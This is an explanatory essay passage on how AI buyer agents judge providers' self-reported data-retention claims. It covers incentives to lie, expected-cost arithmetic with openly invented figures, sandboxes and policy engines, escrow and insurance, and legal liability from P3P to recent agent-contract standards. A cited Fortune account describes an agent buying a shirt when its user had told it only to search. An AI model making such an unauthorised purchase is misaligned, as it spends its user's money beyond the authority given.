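A builder can combine the three approaches. A program applies the firm requirements and calculates a score from the fixed answers. The language model handles text that the program can't, but it doesn't make the final ranking. For instance, it can draft a question to a provider whose answer is unclear.

### Missing, malformed and unproven answers

The program needs a rule for disclosure fields left blank, and the wrong rule will encourage providers to leave them blank. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with college applicants who may submit scores from the SAT, the ACT or both. The college can't tell whether an applicant who sends one score took only one test or is hiding a bad result. If it accepts anyone with a high ACT score and no SAT score, applicants with a high ACT score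 and a low SAT score will withhold their SAT scores.

The researchers call a selection rule truthful if leaving out answers never improves the result:

f(x) ≥ f(x′)

Here x is an applicant's full set of answers, x′ is the same set with some answers removed, and f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. One of their methods gives every answer a positive value and a positive weight, so each answer adds to the score and a blank adds nothing. Under this rule, a translation provider that says it keeps documents for ten years would score at least as well as if it had left the question blank.

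The buyer can return an incomplete form once for completion and then treat any remaining blank as the worst possible answer, which removes the reason to hide an answer. Rejecting every incomplete form would do the same, but it would also exclude providers that leave a blank because they don't know the answer. For example, a small translation company may not know how long its hosting company keeps backups.

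The program should treat a malformed answer, such as "see our website" or "−1 days", as a blank, and do the same with an expired answer. Asking a language model to guess what the provider meant would let the provider benefit from being vague. The program should accept "not applicable" only where it could be true, so a service that receives documents cannot give that answer for retention.

An unproven answer is complete and well formed but has no outside evidence behind it. AEP lets an agent store a record about another agent before the supporting evidence arrives, but the agent relies on a separate set of verified records when it judges trust. A buyer that ignored every unproven claim would have few providers left, so it may prefer to give such claims less weight. How much less should depend on how often they turn out to be false.

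### The translation job in dollars

These figures are invented. Suppose a leak of the 10,000 contracts would cost the company $200,000. The chance of a leak is 0.1% if the provider keeps no data and 0.5% if it keeps data for 30 days. It is 3% if the provider claims to keep no data but does, because such a provider may also sell the contracts or store them carelessly. The expected cost of using a provider is its price plus the chance of a leak times $200,000.

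| Provider | Price | Retention claim | Expected cost if every claim is true | Expected cost if some claims are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | None, unproven | $1,200 | $1,780 |
| B | $1,300 | 30 days | $2,300 | $2,300 |
| C | $1,600 | None, audited | $1,800 | $1,858 |

The last column assumes that 10% of unproven claims to keep no data are false, and 1% of audited ones. It takes B's admission as true, although a provider that kept documents for five years might also declare 30 days. For a provider that charges P and claims to keep nothing, the calculation is:

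Expected cost = P + 200,000 × [0.001(1 − q) + 0.03q] = P + 200 + 5,800q

Here q is the chance that the claim is false. Providers A and C cost the same when 1,200 + 5,800q = 1,858, so C is the better choice if more than about 11% of unproven claims are false.

Nobody has measured q for retention claims. The 9.93% mismatch rate between MCP tools' descriptions and their code measures something else, although it is close to the invented 10%. The choice between A and C depends on q, which the buyer can only guess. It also depends on the cost of a leak, since C becomes cheaper once a leak costs around $230,000, even if q stays at 10%. The chance of a leak is 0.13% with C and 0.39% with A, so a company that could not easily absorb a $200,000 loss would sensibly choose C despite its slightly higher expected cost.

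If C's audit does not cover document deletion, C's claim is as unproven as A's, and its expected cost rises to $2,380, the highest of the three.

### Why false claims win more than their share

The 10% is the share of false claims among all providers that claim to keep no data. The share may be much higher among the providers the agent selects, because a provider that sells its customers' contracts can charge less. If every shortlist holds five providers that make the claim, and each claim has a 10% chance of being false, about 41% of shortlists will include at least one false claim. If a dishonest provider always offers the lowest price on those shortlists, the agent will choose one about 41% of the time. Even if dishonest providers win only half of those shortlists, about 20% of the selected providers' claims will be false, well above the 11% at which C becomes the better choice.

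American health data show a similar pattern. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers falls that put Medicare residents in hospital. Families compare homes on a government website that uses the homes' own reports of falls, so the homes have a reason to leave falls out. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* found that the agencies with the lowest published rates of serious falls were also less likely to report the falls that occurred. A family that chose the agency with the lowest rate would therefore tend to choose one that under-reported, deliberately or not.

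Honest Provider B loses the job whether or not the agent believes A's claim, because an agent that believes it chooses A and an agent that distrusts it chooses C. If the agent believes every claim, B would have to cut its price to $200 to match A's expected cost of $1,200. If B falsely claimed to keep no data, it could charge $1,000. The lie would let B charge $800 more for a single job, so more providers will be tempted to lie as more agents base their choice on this claim.

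### Why silence and honesty don't take care of themselves

In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that sellers will disclose even unflattering facts if buyers read silence as bad news. Suppose four providers keep documents for 0, 10, 20 and 30 days, and none of them can lie. If buyers assume that a silent provider keeps documents for the average of 15 days, the providers with 0 and 10 days gain by disclosing. The remaining two average 25 days, so the provider with 20 days discloses too. The provider with 30 days has nothing to gain by disclosing, but buyers can infer its retention period from its silence.

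The argument assumes that buyers can verify what sellers disclose, or that sellers expect punishment for lying. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman who shows a customer a chart of one furnace's fuel and purchase costs. The customer can wonder which charts the salesman left out only because the chart he shows is trustworthy. But a provider can write "0 days" for data retention whether or not it is true, so if buyers treat a missing answer as bad news, a dishonest provider has a reason to give a false answer instead of a true one.

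Buyers also have to be sceptical enough when information is withheld, and people often aren't. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could disclose private information to another or stay silent. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other players to react, and on average their expectations were right. Many players who received no information were not suspicious enough, unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses.

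A buyer agent rarely gets such feedback about retention, because a leak may occur years later or never come to light. The experiment tested people, so it doesn't show how a language model would interpret a blank. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". An agent's builder can do this by programming the agent to treat a blank as the worst answer.

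Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it carries no expense or penalty and nobody can verify it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that such statements can still carry information, but less as the two sides' interests diverge. A provider that wants the job has an incentive to declare zero days but gains little by inventing a figure of 30, so a buyer can give some weight to a declaration of 30 days.

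A selection rule can also change what services disclose. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) model a game in which one party publishes a rule and the other decides whether to alter its own features, at a cost, to satisfy it. Their example is a school that admits pupils based on how many books their parents own, because the number predicts success. Parents will buy books that nobody reads if the books cost less than a place at the school is worth to them. The school could respond by demanding more books than most parents would pay for. A buyer can't protect itself in the same way by setting a stricter retention requirement, because a service can type "0 days" as easily as "7 days".

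Keeping the rule secret doesn't help for long. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often infer a rule from its results, and a provider can test many descriptions on a buyer agent. The buyer does better relying on features that providers can't fake without giving up something they value. In the researchers' tests on spam reviews, for example, a spammer could avoid detection by deleting a link to malware, but the message would then no longer serve its purpose.

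### Making a false claim unprofitable

For a provider that cares only about money, honesty pays if

p × F > g

where p is the chance that somebody detects the false claim, F is the resulting penalty and g is the gain from making it. If a false claim earns the provider an extra $300 and the chance of detection is 2%, the penalty must exceed $300/0.02, or $15,000. A refund of A's $1,000 price would deter the lie only if the chance of detection were above 30%.

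The condition is harder to meet when a provider tells many customers the same lie. If 100 customers each bring in an extra $300 and the overall chance of detection stays at 2%, the penalty must exceed $1.5 million. More customers may raise the chance of detection, but a provider that secretly stores documents without leaking them could serve thousands before anyone noticed. The penalty can include lost business, forfeited deposits and anything a court imposes.

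A buyer can also increase the chance of detection. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes a mechanism in which the chance of an audit depends on what each party reports. A group of translation buyers could audit one in five providers that claim to keep no data, and few of those that admit to keeping it for 30 days. If such an audit exposed half of the false claims it examined, the chance of detection would be 10%, and a penalty above $3,000 would be enough to outweigh a $300 gain.

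The buyer agent's selection rule can reduce the gain from making an unproven claim. In the translation example, if the agent accepts every claim, claiming "0 days" is worth $800 more than claiming "30 days". If it assumes that 10% of unproven claims are false, the advantage falls to $220, and at about 14% it disappears. The company could announce that it will count any unproven claim of zero retention as 30 days. Provider A's expected cost would then be $2,000 and the agent would choose C, which gives A a reason to pay for an audit. However, this policy will sometimes lead the company to reject a cheap provider whose claim was true.

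### Limits that work even if the provider lied

A buyer can reduce the damage from a false disclosure by giving each service only the data and permissions it needs. The translation company could upload the contracts one batch at a time instead of opening its document store to the provider. It could also replace names, prices and account numbers with placeholders and restore them later. Suppose this reduces the cost of a leak from $200,000 to $20,000. With the same 10% and 1% rates of false claims, A's expected cost falls to $1,078, B's to $1,400 and C's to about $1,626. Even if A's claim were certainly false, its expected cost would be $1,600, slightly less than C's, and B, whose disclosure is honest, would be the best choice. Placeholders take work to insert, though, and a contract's terms may still reveal who signed it.

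A buyer that runs a tool on its own machine can put it in a sandbox without access to the internet or to files the tool doesn't need. The Model Context Protocol maintainers also suggest policy engines, which are programs that apply rules such as "no destructive tools without approval" or block tools that connect to outside systems once the agent has read private data. A policy engine can use tool annotations that aren't fully trustworthy if it compares them with other signals.

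Spending caps limit what an agent can lose by paying the wrong provider. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol records a user's authorisation in a signed mandate. If the user is present, the mandate covers a particular basket of goods. Otherwise, it sets general limits within which the agent may buy. A $2,000 cap would prevent an excessive bill for the translations but would not limit the loss from a $200,000 leak. Louck and colleagues note that a purchase based on a false claim can also comply fully with the mandate, because the user authorised that kind of purchase.

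A person's approval is most useful when a mistake would be expensive or irreversible. The company could require approval before the agent sends confidential documents to a new provider, and whenever two candidates are as close as A and C. The request should show the price, the provider's data retention claim, the evidence for that claim and the runner-up. But if the agent asks about every call, the person may stop reading the requests.

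### Escrow and insurance

Hua and colleagues propose the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding payments and compensating users when an agent's work goes wrong. For a job in which the user risks only the fee, such as writing a report, a third party holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator accepts the work, and refunds the user if the work fails.

Some jobs require the user to hand over more than the fee before seeing any result, as when an agent exchanges currency. For these, the standard adds an underwriter, which works like an insurer:

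1. The underwriter estimates the risk, sets a premium for the user and may demand collateral from the provider.
2. If the user pays the premium and the provider posts the collateral, the underwriter covers specified losses.
3. If either refuses, the job can go ahead only if a human user signs to accept the full risk.
4. After a covered failure, the provider forfeits collateral and the underwriter pays the rest of the claim, up to an agreed limit.

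The researchers simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. The underwriter set its premium as follows:

Premium = p(1 − s)M(1 + λ)

Here p is the estimated chance of failure, M is the money at risk, s is the share of M that the collateral covers, and λ is the underwriter's markup. With accurate risk estimates and no markup, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent because its premiums only matched its expected payouts, which left no margin for bad luck. A 10% markup kept it solvent. At a 100% markup, users bought cover for only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by only 24%.

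Those reductions leave out the premiums that users paid, so the net benefit was smaller. The researchers chose the failure rate and people's behaviour for a stress test, so the percentages don't predict what would happen in a real market. Two of the six researchers work for t54.ai, which publishes the standard's software, and another is affiliated with Virtuals ACP, which runs a protocol for trade between agents.

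The simulation also shows how insurance can fail. When the underwriter mistook every risky job for a safe one, users bought its insurance for 82% of jobs because the premiums were low, and the underwriter finished far deeper in debt than in the first case. Low premiums and high demand for insurance are therefore not evidence that a provider is safe.

For the translation job, escrow would protect the company against missing or useless translations but would not keep the contracts confidential, because a provider that delivered good work and secretly kept copies would still pass the evaluation and collect its fee. Insurance against a leak would need a claims period lasting years, a way to prove which provider was responsible, and an agreed value for the harm. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that privacy harm has no agreed monetary measure.

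The threat of losing collateral could in principle keep a provider honest, but $15,000 is a lot to deposit for a $1,000 job. The simulation assumes that only 10% of providers would post collateral equal to the full amount at risk. A large provider could more easily post one deposit to cover all its customers, as long as the deposit grew with the number of people the provider could deceive.

### Whether limits make disclosures unnecessary

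Developers who rely on sandboxes could argue that the provider's statement adds nothing if a limit works, and that a dishonest provider's statement won't help if the limit fails. This is largely right for a tool that the buyer runs itself.

The argument is much weaker for a remote service that must read the documents to do its job, because the buyer's sandbox can't control what the provider keeps. The company can remove names and prices but not the whole text, so some risk remains, and providers may differ in how they handle it. Limits also add work. If the company treated every service as hostile, it would have to redact every document and approve every call, even calls to services that present almost no danger. Imperfect disclosures can still help it decide where to apply the strictest limits, as long as an unproven claim is never enough to remove a limit that prevents serious harm.

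A disclosure also puts the provider's promise on record. If A declares that it keeps documents for "0 days" and an investigator finds the contracts on A's servers a month later, the company can show that the statement was false. Without that declaration, the company would have to establish after a leak what A had agreed to do.

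## Who answers when a disclosure is false

Suppose the buyer agent sends the 10,000 contracts to Provider A because A declares that it keeps documents for "0 days". A actually keeps them for 30 days, and on day 20 a thief copies them from its servers. The leak costs the company $200,000. The company may try to recover the money from A, from the registry that listed A, from anybody who certified A, or from the maker of the buyer agent. The other parties to the contracts may also sue the company for sending their confidential terms to A. The outcome would depend on the country and on what the parties had agreed, but almost anywhere A's lawyers could object that nobody at the company ever read the words "0 days".

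### Whether software can be deceived

A claim for misrepresentation usually requires a false statement, someone who relied on it, and a resulting loss. The provider that published the disclosure could argue that only a program read it, and that a program can't believe or rely on anything.

The company's best reply is that a person relied on the statement through the program. Somebody at the company told the agent to favour short retention periods, and the agent sent the contracts to A because A's answer fitted that instruction. England has dealt with the objection by statute, at least for the crime of fraud. Under section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a machine, whether or not a human is involved. The question is less settled for compensation claims, which follow other rules.

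This question came up with P3P, a format websites used to describe their privacy practices to browsers. In October 2001, the legal publisher BNA interviewed David Medine, a former lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He saw a good chance of a case against any company that misrepresented its privacy policy in P3P, under section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. He also warned that companies treated P3P as a technical problem, and that their engineers wrote the codes without consulting the legal department or realising that they might be creating legal liability. Engineers who write tool annotations could easily make the same mistake.

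Benjamin Wright, a lawyer in Dallas, invented a token, DSA, that meant "disavow P3P and P3P liability". A company would add it to the end of its site's normal codes. Wright compared this to an ordinary disclaimer of warranty. He thought the codes were too rigid to be legal promises, since a company couldn't use them to say that it normally kept data private but would give everything to the FBI after a major terrorist attack.

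He had a point about exceptions, which fixed answers still handle badly. But his solution let a site disown a statement while still using it to get cookies past Internet Explorer, which ignored the extra token. Cranor (2002), who chaired the group writing the specification, replied that the token basically meant "just kidding". Unknown tokens did not change a policy's meaning under the specification, so the site was still making a statement about its practices. She added that many people expected the FTC to regard the trick as deceptive.

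Regulators from several countries took a similar view later that year. They agreed that a P3P policy "constitutes a representation to consumers on which they can be expected to rely" (quoted by Leon and colleagues), though this was an opinion, not a ruling. By September 2010, the FTC had still not acted against anyone over a deceptive machine-readable policy, although it appeared to have the authority.

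### Del Vecchio v. Amazon

In 2011, a group of users sued Amazon in a federal court in Washington State. They alleged that its meaningless P3P code had tricked Internet Explorer into accepting cookies. They also objected to Amazon's use of Flash cookies, which browser settings did not control at the time. The court ruled twice on whether the case could go ahead.

| Claim | December 2011 | June 2012 |
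|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Dismissed | Dismissed permanently |
| Washington's Consumer Protection Act | Dismissed | Allowed to continue for the time being |
| Trespass (interference with the users' computers) | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Unjust enrichment | Dismissed | Allowed to continue for the time being |

The users had trouble showing harm. The computer fraud claim required a loss of at least $5,000. They argued that their personal information was worth more than that to Amazon, but the court said the loss had to be their own. None alleged trying to sell their information and being turned down because Amazon had already sold or publicised it. None had noticed their computer running more slowly. One had bought pet supplies from Amazon and then received junk mail about pet products, but the court found any link too speculative.

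In the privacy suit against Amazon, the court never decided whether deceiving a browser counts as deceiving its user. Balasubramani, in *The Cookie Crumbles for Amazon Privacy Plaintiffs*, was surprised that the site's P3P code, which describes its privacy practices to browsers, received so little attention. He noted that the court also left open whether the code contained an implied promise, since it was "a string of code directed at a machine, rather than a human".

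Two claims survived the second ruling, partly because Washington's consumer law requires an injury to the plaintiff's business or property but not financial damages. According to Balasubramani's *Plaintiffs Squeak Past Motion to Dismiss in Amazon P3P Case*, the court also wanted more evidence on whether the users had authorised what Amazon did. It let the plaintiffs gather limited evidence, which the lawyer Brian Ryoo reported covered Amazon's conditions and privacy notice, where they appeared on the site, and how each plaintiff had used the site. The judge thought these documents would very likely defeat the remaining claims, but he never had to decide because the case ended on 15 November 2012 in a settlement. The terms were secret, but Inside Privacy reported that the settlement covered only the individual plaintiff.

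The company in the translation example could show harm more easily after a leak, because it could point to a $200,000 loss. It would again struggle to show harm if A had kept the contracts but nobody had stolen them. The company can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on a fixed payment for any breach of the retention promise. Courts generally enforce such a clause if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm, but not if it is a punishment.

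Amazon's written notice is a more worrying precedent for buyers because the judge gave it more weight than the code. If A's agent card declares "0 days" and its terms of service permit 30, a court might hold the company to the terms. The buyer agent should compare the two before it buys. A large customer could insist on a clause saying that the structured answers prevail if the documents conflict.

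### Contracts that no person reads

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, completed a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It applies the same principle to cross-border trade, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*. The model law has no legal force in a country until that country enacts it.

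A therefore can't escape its promise just because two programs made the deal. But UETA does not settle which terms a buyer agent accepts if the provider has only posted them on its website. Courts have often held people to posted terms that were easy to find, even without a click on "I agree". Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E*, a guide to the legal background of a standard for agents' contracts, notes that judges developed this doctrine for human customers, and it found no binding authority on whether an agent's purchase on such terms commits its principal. If the terms don't bind the company, it may escape a clause limiting A's liability, but it may also lose a retention promise made in the same document.

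Agency law, the law on acting for someone else, may not fill the gap. It binds a principal to what a human agent does with the principal's authority, and sometimes to what the agent only appeared to have authority to do. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that these rules should apply to software only by analogy. They use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve, such as how to limit an agent's authority and keep it loyal to its user. In their view, software is a tool, and treating it as a person could eventually give it legal personhood and let companies avoid responsibility for what it does.

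In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount, and the airline refused to honour it. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in 2024. It also saw no reason why the customer should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the airline's website.

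If an AI system wrote A's agent card, A would probably do no better by blaming the system than the airline did. The tribunal's second point also favours a buyer more than the judge's attitude in the Amazon case does. However, the airline's customer was a person who had read the statement himself, and a small-claims tribunal's decision does not bind other courts.

Other scholars give agency law a larger role. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Desai and Riedl discuss, would have the law presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. But they too regard the main question as which people should answer for the use of AI, and when. On either view, the company could not shift liability to its buyer agent.

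### Claims and defences

The table lists the main arguments after the leak. The third row applies only if A had obtained a certificate, which it did not have in the original example.

| Who might answer | Legal ground | Likely defence | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | Breach of contract, misrepresentation or a deceptive practice | The terms allowed 30 days or limited A's liability | The declaration, the terms and A's storage logs |
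| The registry | A false statement of its own, or inaction after a warning | It only repeated A's words | The listing as displayed, and earlier complaints |
| The certifier | A careless or misdescribed audit | It owed the buyer no duty, or the audit did not cover deletion | The audit's scope, date and working papers |
| The maker of the buyer agent | Breach of contract, careless design or misleading marketing | A lied, or the company chose the rule | The software version, the prompt and the data the model received |
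| The company itself | Breach of a duty of confidentiality or of data protection law | It took reasonable care and A deceived it | The selection rule, the approvals and the alternatives |

The company would probably pursue **Provider A** first. If the retention promise was part of the contract, the company normally has to prove only that A broke it, not that A knew it was false. But the terms might limit A's liability to the fee, in which case the company would recover only $1,000 of its $200,000. Courts often refuse to apply such limits to deliberate fraud, so the company could recover far more by proving that A knew the promise was false. Evidence that an engineer chose to set the storage system to 30 days would help prove this. If A honestly believed that its hosting company deleted everything, fraud would be much harder to prove.

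The FTC can act against a deceptive practice without proving that anyone lost money, which avoids the problem that defeated most of the claims against Amazon. Private buyers can't sue under section 5 of the FTC Act, though. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes three FTC AI cases from 2024. One was against DoNotPay for exaggerating what its "AI lawyer" could do, and the other two were about promises that customers would make money. All three concerned marketing, so they don't show how the FTC would treat a false value that only software reads.

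**The registry** has stronger protection. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally shields online services from liability for what other people post on them. EU law similarly protects hosts unless they learn of illegal content and fail to act. Neither protection covers a registry's own statements. The company's claim would be weak if the registry had merely copied A's card, but much stronger if it had added a "zero retention verified" badge without checking.

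A certifier can face legal action for misdescribing its own work, as TRUSTe did after it skipped reviews it had promised. A buyer that has no contract with the certifier has a harder case, because it usually has to show that the certifier expected such buyers to rely on the certificate. Many audit reports name the people who may use them, partly for this reason.

**The maker of the buyer agent** has a good defence if its software correctly processed a false disclosure, but a poor one if the software turned a blank into "0 days" or dropped the retention field before it reached the model. The maker might also have steered the choice towards A in return for a commission. Genasci Smith and colleagues would make this a breach of a duty of loyalty, which they want to impose both on those who train the underlying models and on those who offer agents to users. Their example is Amazon's shopping agent,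 whose users don't learn how it weighs Amazon's own products against others. They aim the proposal at consumer services, especially in fields such as finance and health, so it might not cover a company buying translations. It also would not help anyone whose loyal agent relied on a false claim.

Being deceived may only partly excuse the company. If it promised the other parties that their terms would stay confidential, it may have broken that promise regardless of how carefully it chose A. Contracts also often contain personal data, such as names. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that hands such data to a processor to choose one offering sufficient guarantees. It also requires a written agreement covering, among other things, what happens to the data when the service ends, and a disclosure field containing "0 days" does not replace that agreement.

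### What the newer EU laws cover

The EU's AI Act requires some AI companies to inform their customers, but those duties would do little about A's claim. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. If A built its translation service on such a model, A would be entitled to the documentation, but its customers would not.

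The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover accuracy and foreseeable risks. A system is high-risk mainly because of its intended use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and translating commercial contracts normally doesn't count. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, for most such systems until December 2027 at the latest, so a buyer relying on them should first confirm the date in force. Genasci Smith and colleagues criticise the whole approach because it assesses harm by predefined categories. An agent can cause harm outside those categories that its user never sees, for example by choosing services that pay the agent's operator a commission.

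The new Product Liability Directive, which each EU country applies through its own legislation, covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if the manufacturer doesn't comply.

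The directive would not help with the leaked contracts. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. The directive is more relevant to a false "read-only" hint. Suppose a personal assistant relies on the hint, calls the tool and deletes someone's family photographs. The owner could argue that the tool, the assistant or both were defective. The hint would be evidence of how safe the owner was entitled to expect the tool to be, but information is not a product under the directive, so the owner couldn't base the claim on the false hint alone.

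### Records that make a claim provable

A false P3P policy was of little use in court if nobody could prove that the website had published it. In a 2002 presentation, *Future Versions of P3P*, the W3C's Ivan Herman acknowledged that the standard offered no way to prove that a particular communication had taken place. A company could change its policy file after a complaint and deny having published the old version. W3C's *XML signed policy specification* (2003), a proposal for later versions of P3P, would have let sites publish signed policies for use as legal evidence. A user's software could have been set to require a signature in some circumstances.

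A buyer agent can collect most of the necessary evidence itself if its builder plans for this in advance.

| Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| The full disclosure as received, with its address, time, hash and any signature | What A stated |
| The version of the service and a copy of the terms | Which service and contract the statement covered |
| The answers of every candidate, including those rejected | That the company had an alternative |
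| The selection rule, model version and prompt | Why the agent chose A |
| The principal's instructions and any human approval | That the agent had permission |
| The receipt and a list of the files sent | That A received the contracts |

The answers from rejected candidates help show that the false statement changed the agent's choice. Under the invented figures used earlier, the agent estimated A's expected cost at $1,780 and chose it over C at $1,858. If A had truthfully declared 30 days, its expected cost would have been $2,000, and the agent would have chosen C. If an ordinary program made the choice, an expert can rerun the calculation in front of a judge. If a language model made it, the expert can only run the model many times with the false answer and with the true one and compare how often it picks A, and even that may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

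A keeps its own records, and the company can alter its logs as easily as A can alter its card. The company can make its logs more credible by sending their hashes to an outside timestamping service when it makes the purchase. It should also keep the full text of each disclosure, because nobody can reconstruct the text from its hash.

None of these records proves that A kept the contracts. Evidence of that has to come from A's servers, perhaps through a court order, or from a trap, such as a dummy contract that turns up somewhere after A should have deleted it.

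### What payment records leave out

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to search for one. The retailer recorded the order, the agent's provider recorded the instruction, and the payment service recorded the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have accepted an access token that the user approved weeks earlier for purchases in general, and it could not see the new instruction.

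The article lists what would be needed to close the gap:

- a verifiable link between the user's account, the particular agent and the task
- limits that apply to that task
- a way to connect the records of every company involved
- a check before each action
- records that reveal any later alteration

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies some of this. Its signed mandates record what the user authorised and, if someone disputes the transaction, its records can show what information each participant received. These could help establish that the company's agent had permission to spend $1,000 on translation. But a payment record need not include A's retention answer, C's rival offer or the rule the agent used to choose between A and C, so those have to come from the buyer agent's own logs.

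The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the United States on 21 July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority and keeping auditable records. According to Fortune, the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across the companies involved.

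### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that resolves disputes outside the courts, launched the Legal Context Protocol (LCP) in June 2026 with Integra Ledger, a blockchain company that works with the legal industry. Google, IBM and several blockchain organisations are among the founding contributors. LCP is an open standard for finding the terms of an agent's purchase and proving later what they were. At its fullest, it works roughly like this:

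1. The provider publishes a small file at a fixed address on its website. The file gives the location of its terms and a hash of the document.
2. The buyer agent downloads the terms and checks that their hash matches the one quoted for the transaction.
3. The buyer's key signs the hash to record acceptance, the payment record includes the hash, and each side keeps a copy of the terms.
4. If a dispute arises, either side can calculate the hash of its copy and compare it with the recorded one.

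If A later changed the retention period in its terms from 0 days to 30, the company could prove which version applied without relying on A's records. The file can also name the governing law and a forum for disputes.

*The Standard*, a Legal Context Protocol (LCP) document published before the launch, makes only one field compulsory, the address of the terms. A provider can therefore comply without publishing a hash or asking for a signature, which would leave a buyer with no better proof than an ordinary web page provides. Builders should check which features a provider uses before treating LCP support as a reason to choose it.

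LCP covers the terms document, not the agent card or the tool annotations. A false "0 days" in a card would not be in the record unless the terms repeated it or referred to the card's exact text. A company that asks providers its own questions could solve this by requiring them to attach their answers to the terms before the agent accepts them.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, LCP proves what the parties agreed but doesn't make the agreement enforceable. It also doesn't resolve model mistakes or questions about an agent's authority. Even a perfect record of a promise doesn't show that the promise is true.

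The AAA has a financial interest in the standard because it earns fees from arbitration, and one of the Legal Context Protocol's worked examples names the AAA's rules as the method for settling disputes. Arbitration may be quicker than a lawsuit, and its decisions may be easier to enforce abroad. But those decisions are usually private, so even many arbitrated disputes about false disclosures might do nothing to settle the question from the Amazon case. *ADRP* (2026), an individual's draft on the Internet Engineering Task Force's website, proposes adding an arbitration agreement to AP2's mandates and collecting signed rulings as precedents.

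### Where the liability should fall

Melcher, Culp and Harned, writing from a law firm's perspective in *Building Responsible AI Agents*, say the division of liability among developers, platforms and users is unresolved. They advise developers to log the terms their agents accept and document their efforts to comply with the law, and note that developers may try to pass liability on to platforms. Each group would prefer another to pay, but there are also reasonable arguments for holding each of them liable.

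The case for making providers liable is that they know how long they keep documents and can correct a false answer at almost no cost. But they can be hard to find, and damages can be hard to collect. A provider may be a small company abroad, or known to the buyer only as a cryptocurrency wallet. Ling and colleagues could trace only a small part of the money in x402 payments to a named service. A buyer who wins a $200,000 judgment is unlikely to collect much of it from a provider that can abandon its wallet and start again.

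Deployers are easier to find than providers, and they decide how much to entrust to an unfamiliar service. If the company has to compensate the people whose contracts leaked, it has a reason to redact contracts, demand an audit or buy insurance. Genasci Smith and colleagues would put a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers because users can't see which options an agent rejected or how it made its choice. But a rule that held only the deployer liable would let a provider that lied keep its profit. It would also be hard on a small business that had no practical way to check the claim, unless it could recover its loss from the provider.

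Registries are well placed to remove a provider from many buyers' shortlists at once. They can confirm a company's identity and record complaints, but they can't see its backups any better than a buyer can. If registries had to pay for every false retention claim, they would probably charge high fees or accept only large companies, and small honest providers would lose their listings. By contrast, the registry in the AI AGENT Act would, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, list providers of agents that meet baseline privacy and security standards, so it would cover the makers of buyer agents, not necessarily the services those agents choose.

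Holding each party responsible for what it controls is probably the most workable approach. The provider would answer for the truth of its disclosure, and the deployer for the data it sent and the checks it skipped. The maker of the buyer agent would answer for misreading a disclosure or steering the choice. A registry would answer for its own badges, and for keeping a listing after it had good evidence that the disclosure was false. Nobody would answer for losses that an untraceable provider caused and no other party could have prevented. A registry could cover some of these losses by requiring a deposit from providers that want to advertise zero retention, though the deposit would have to be small enough for honest newcomers to afford.
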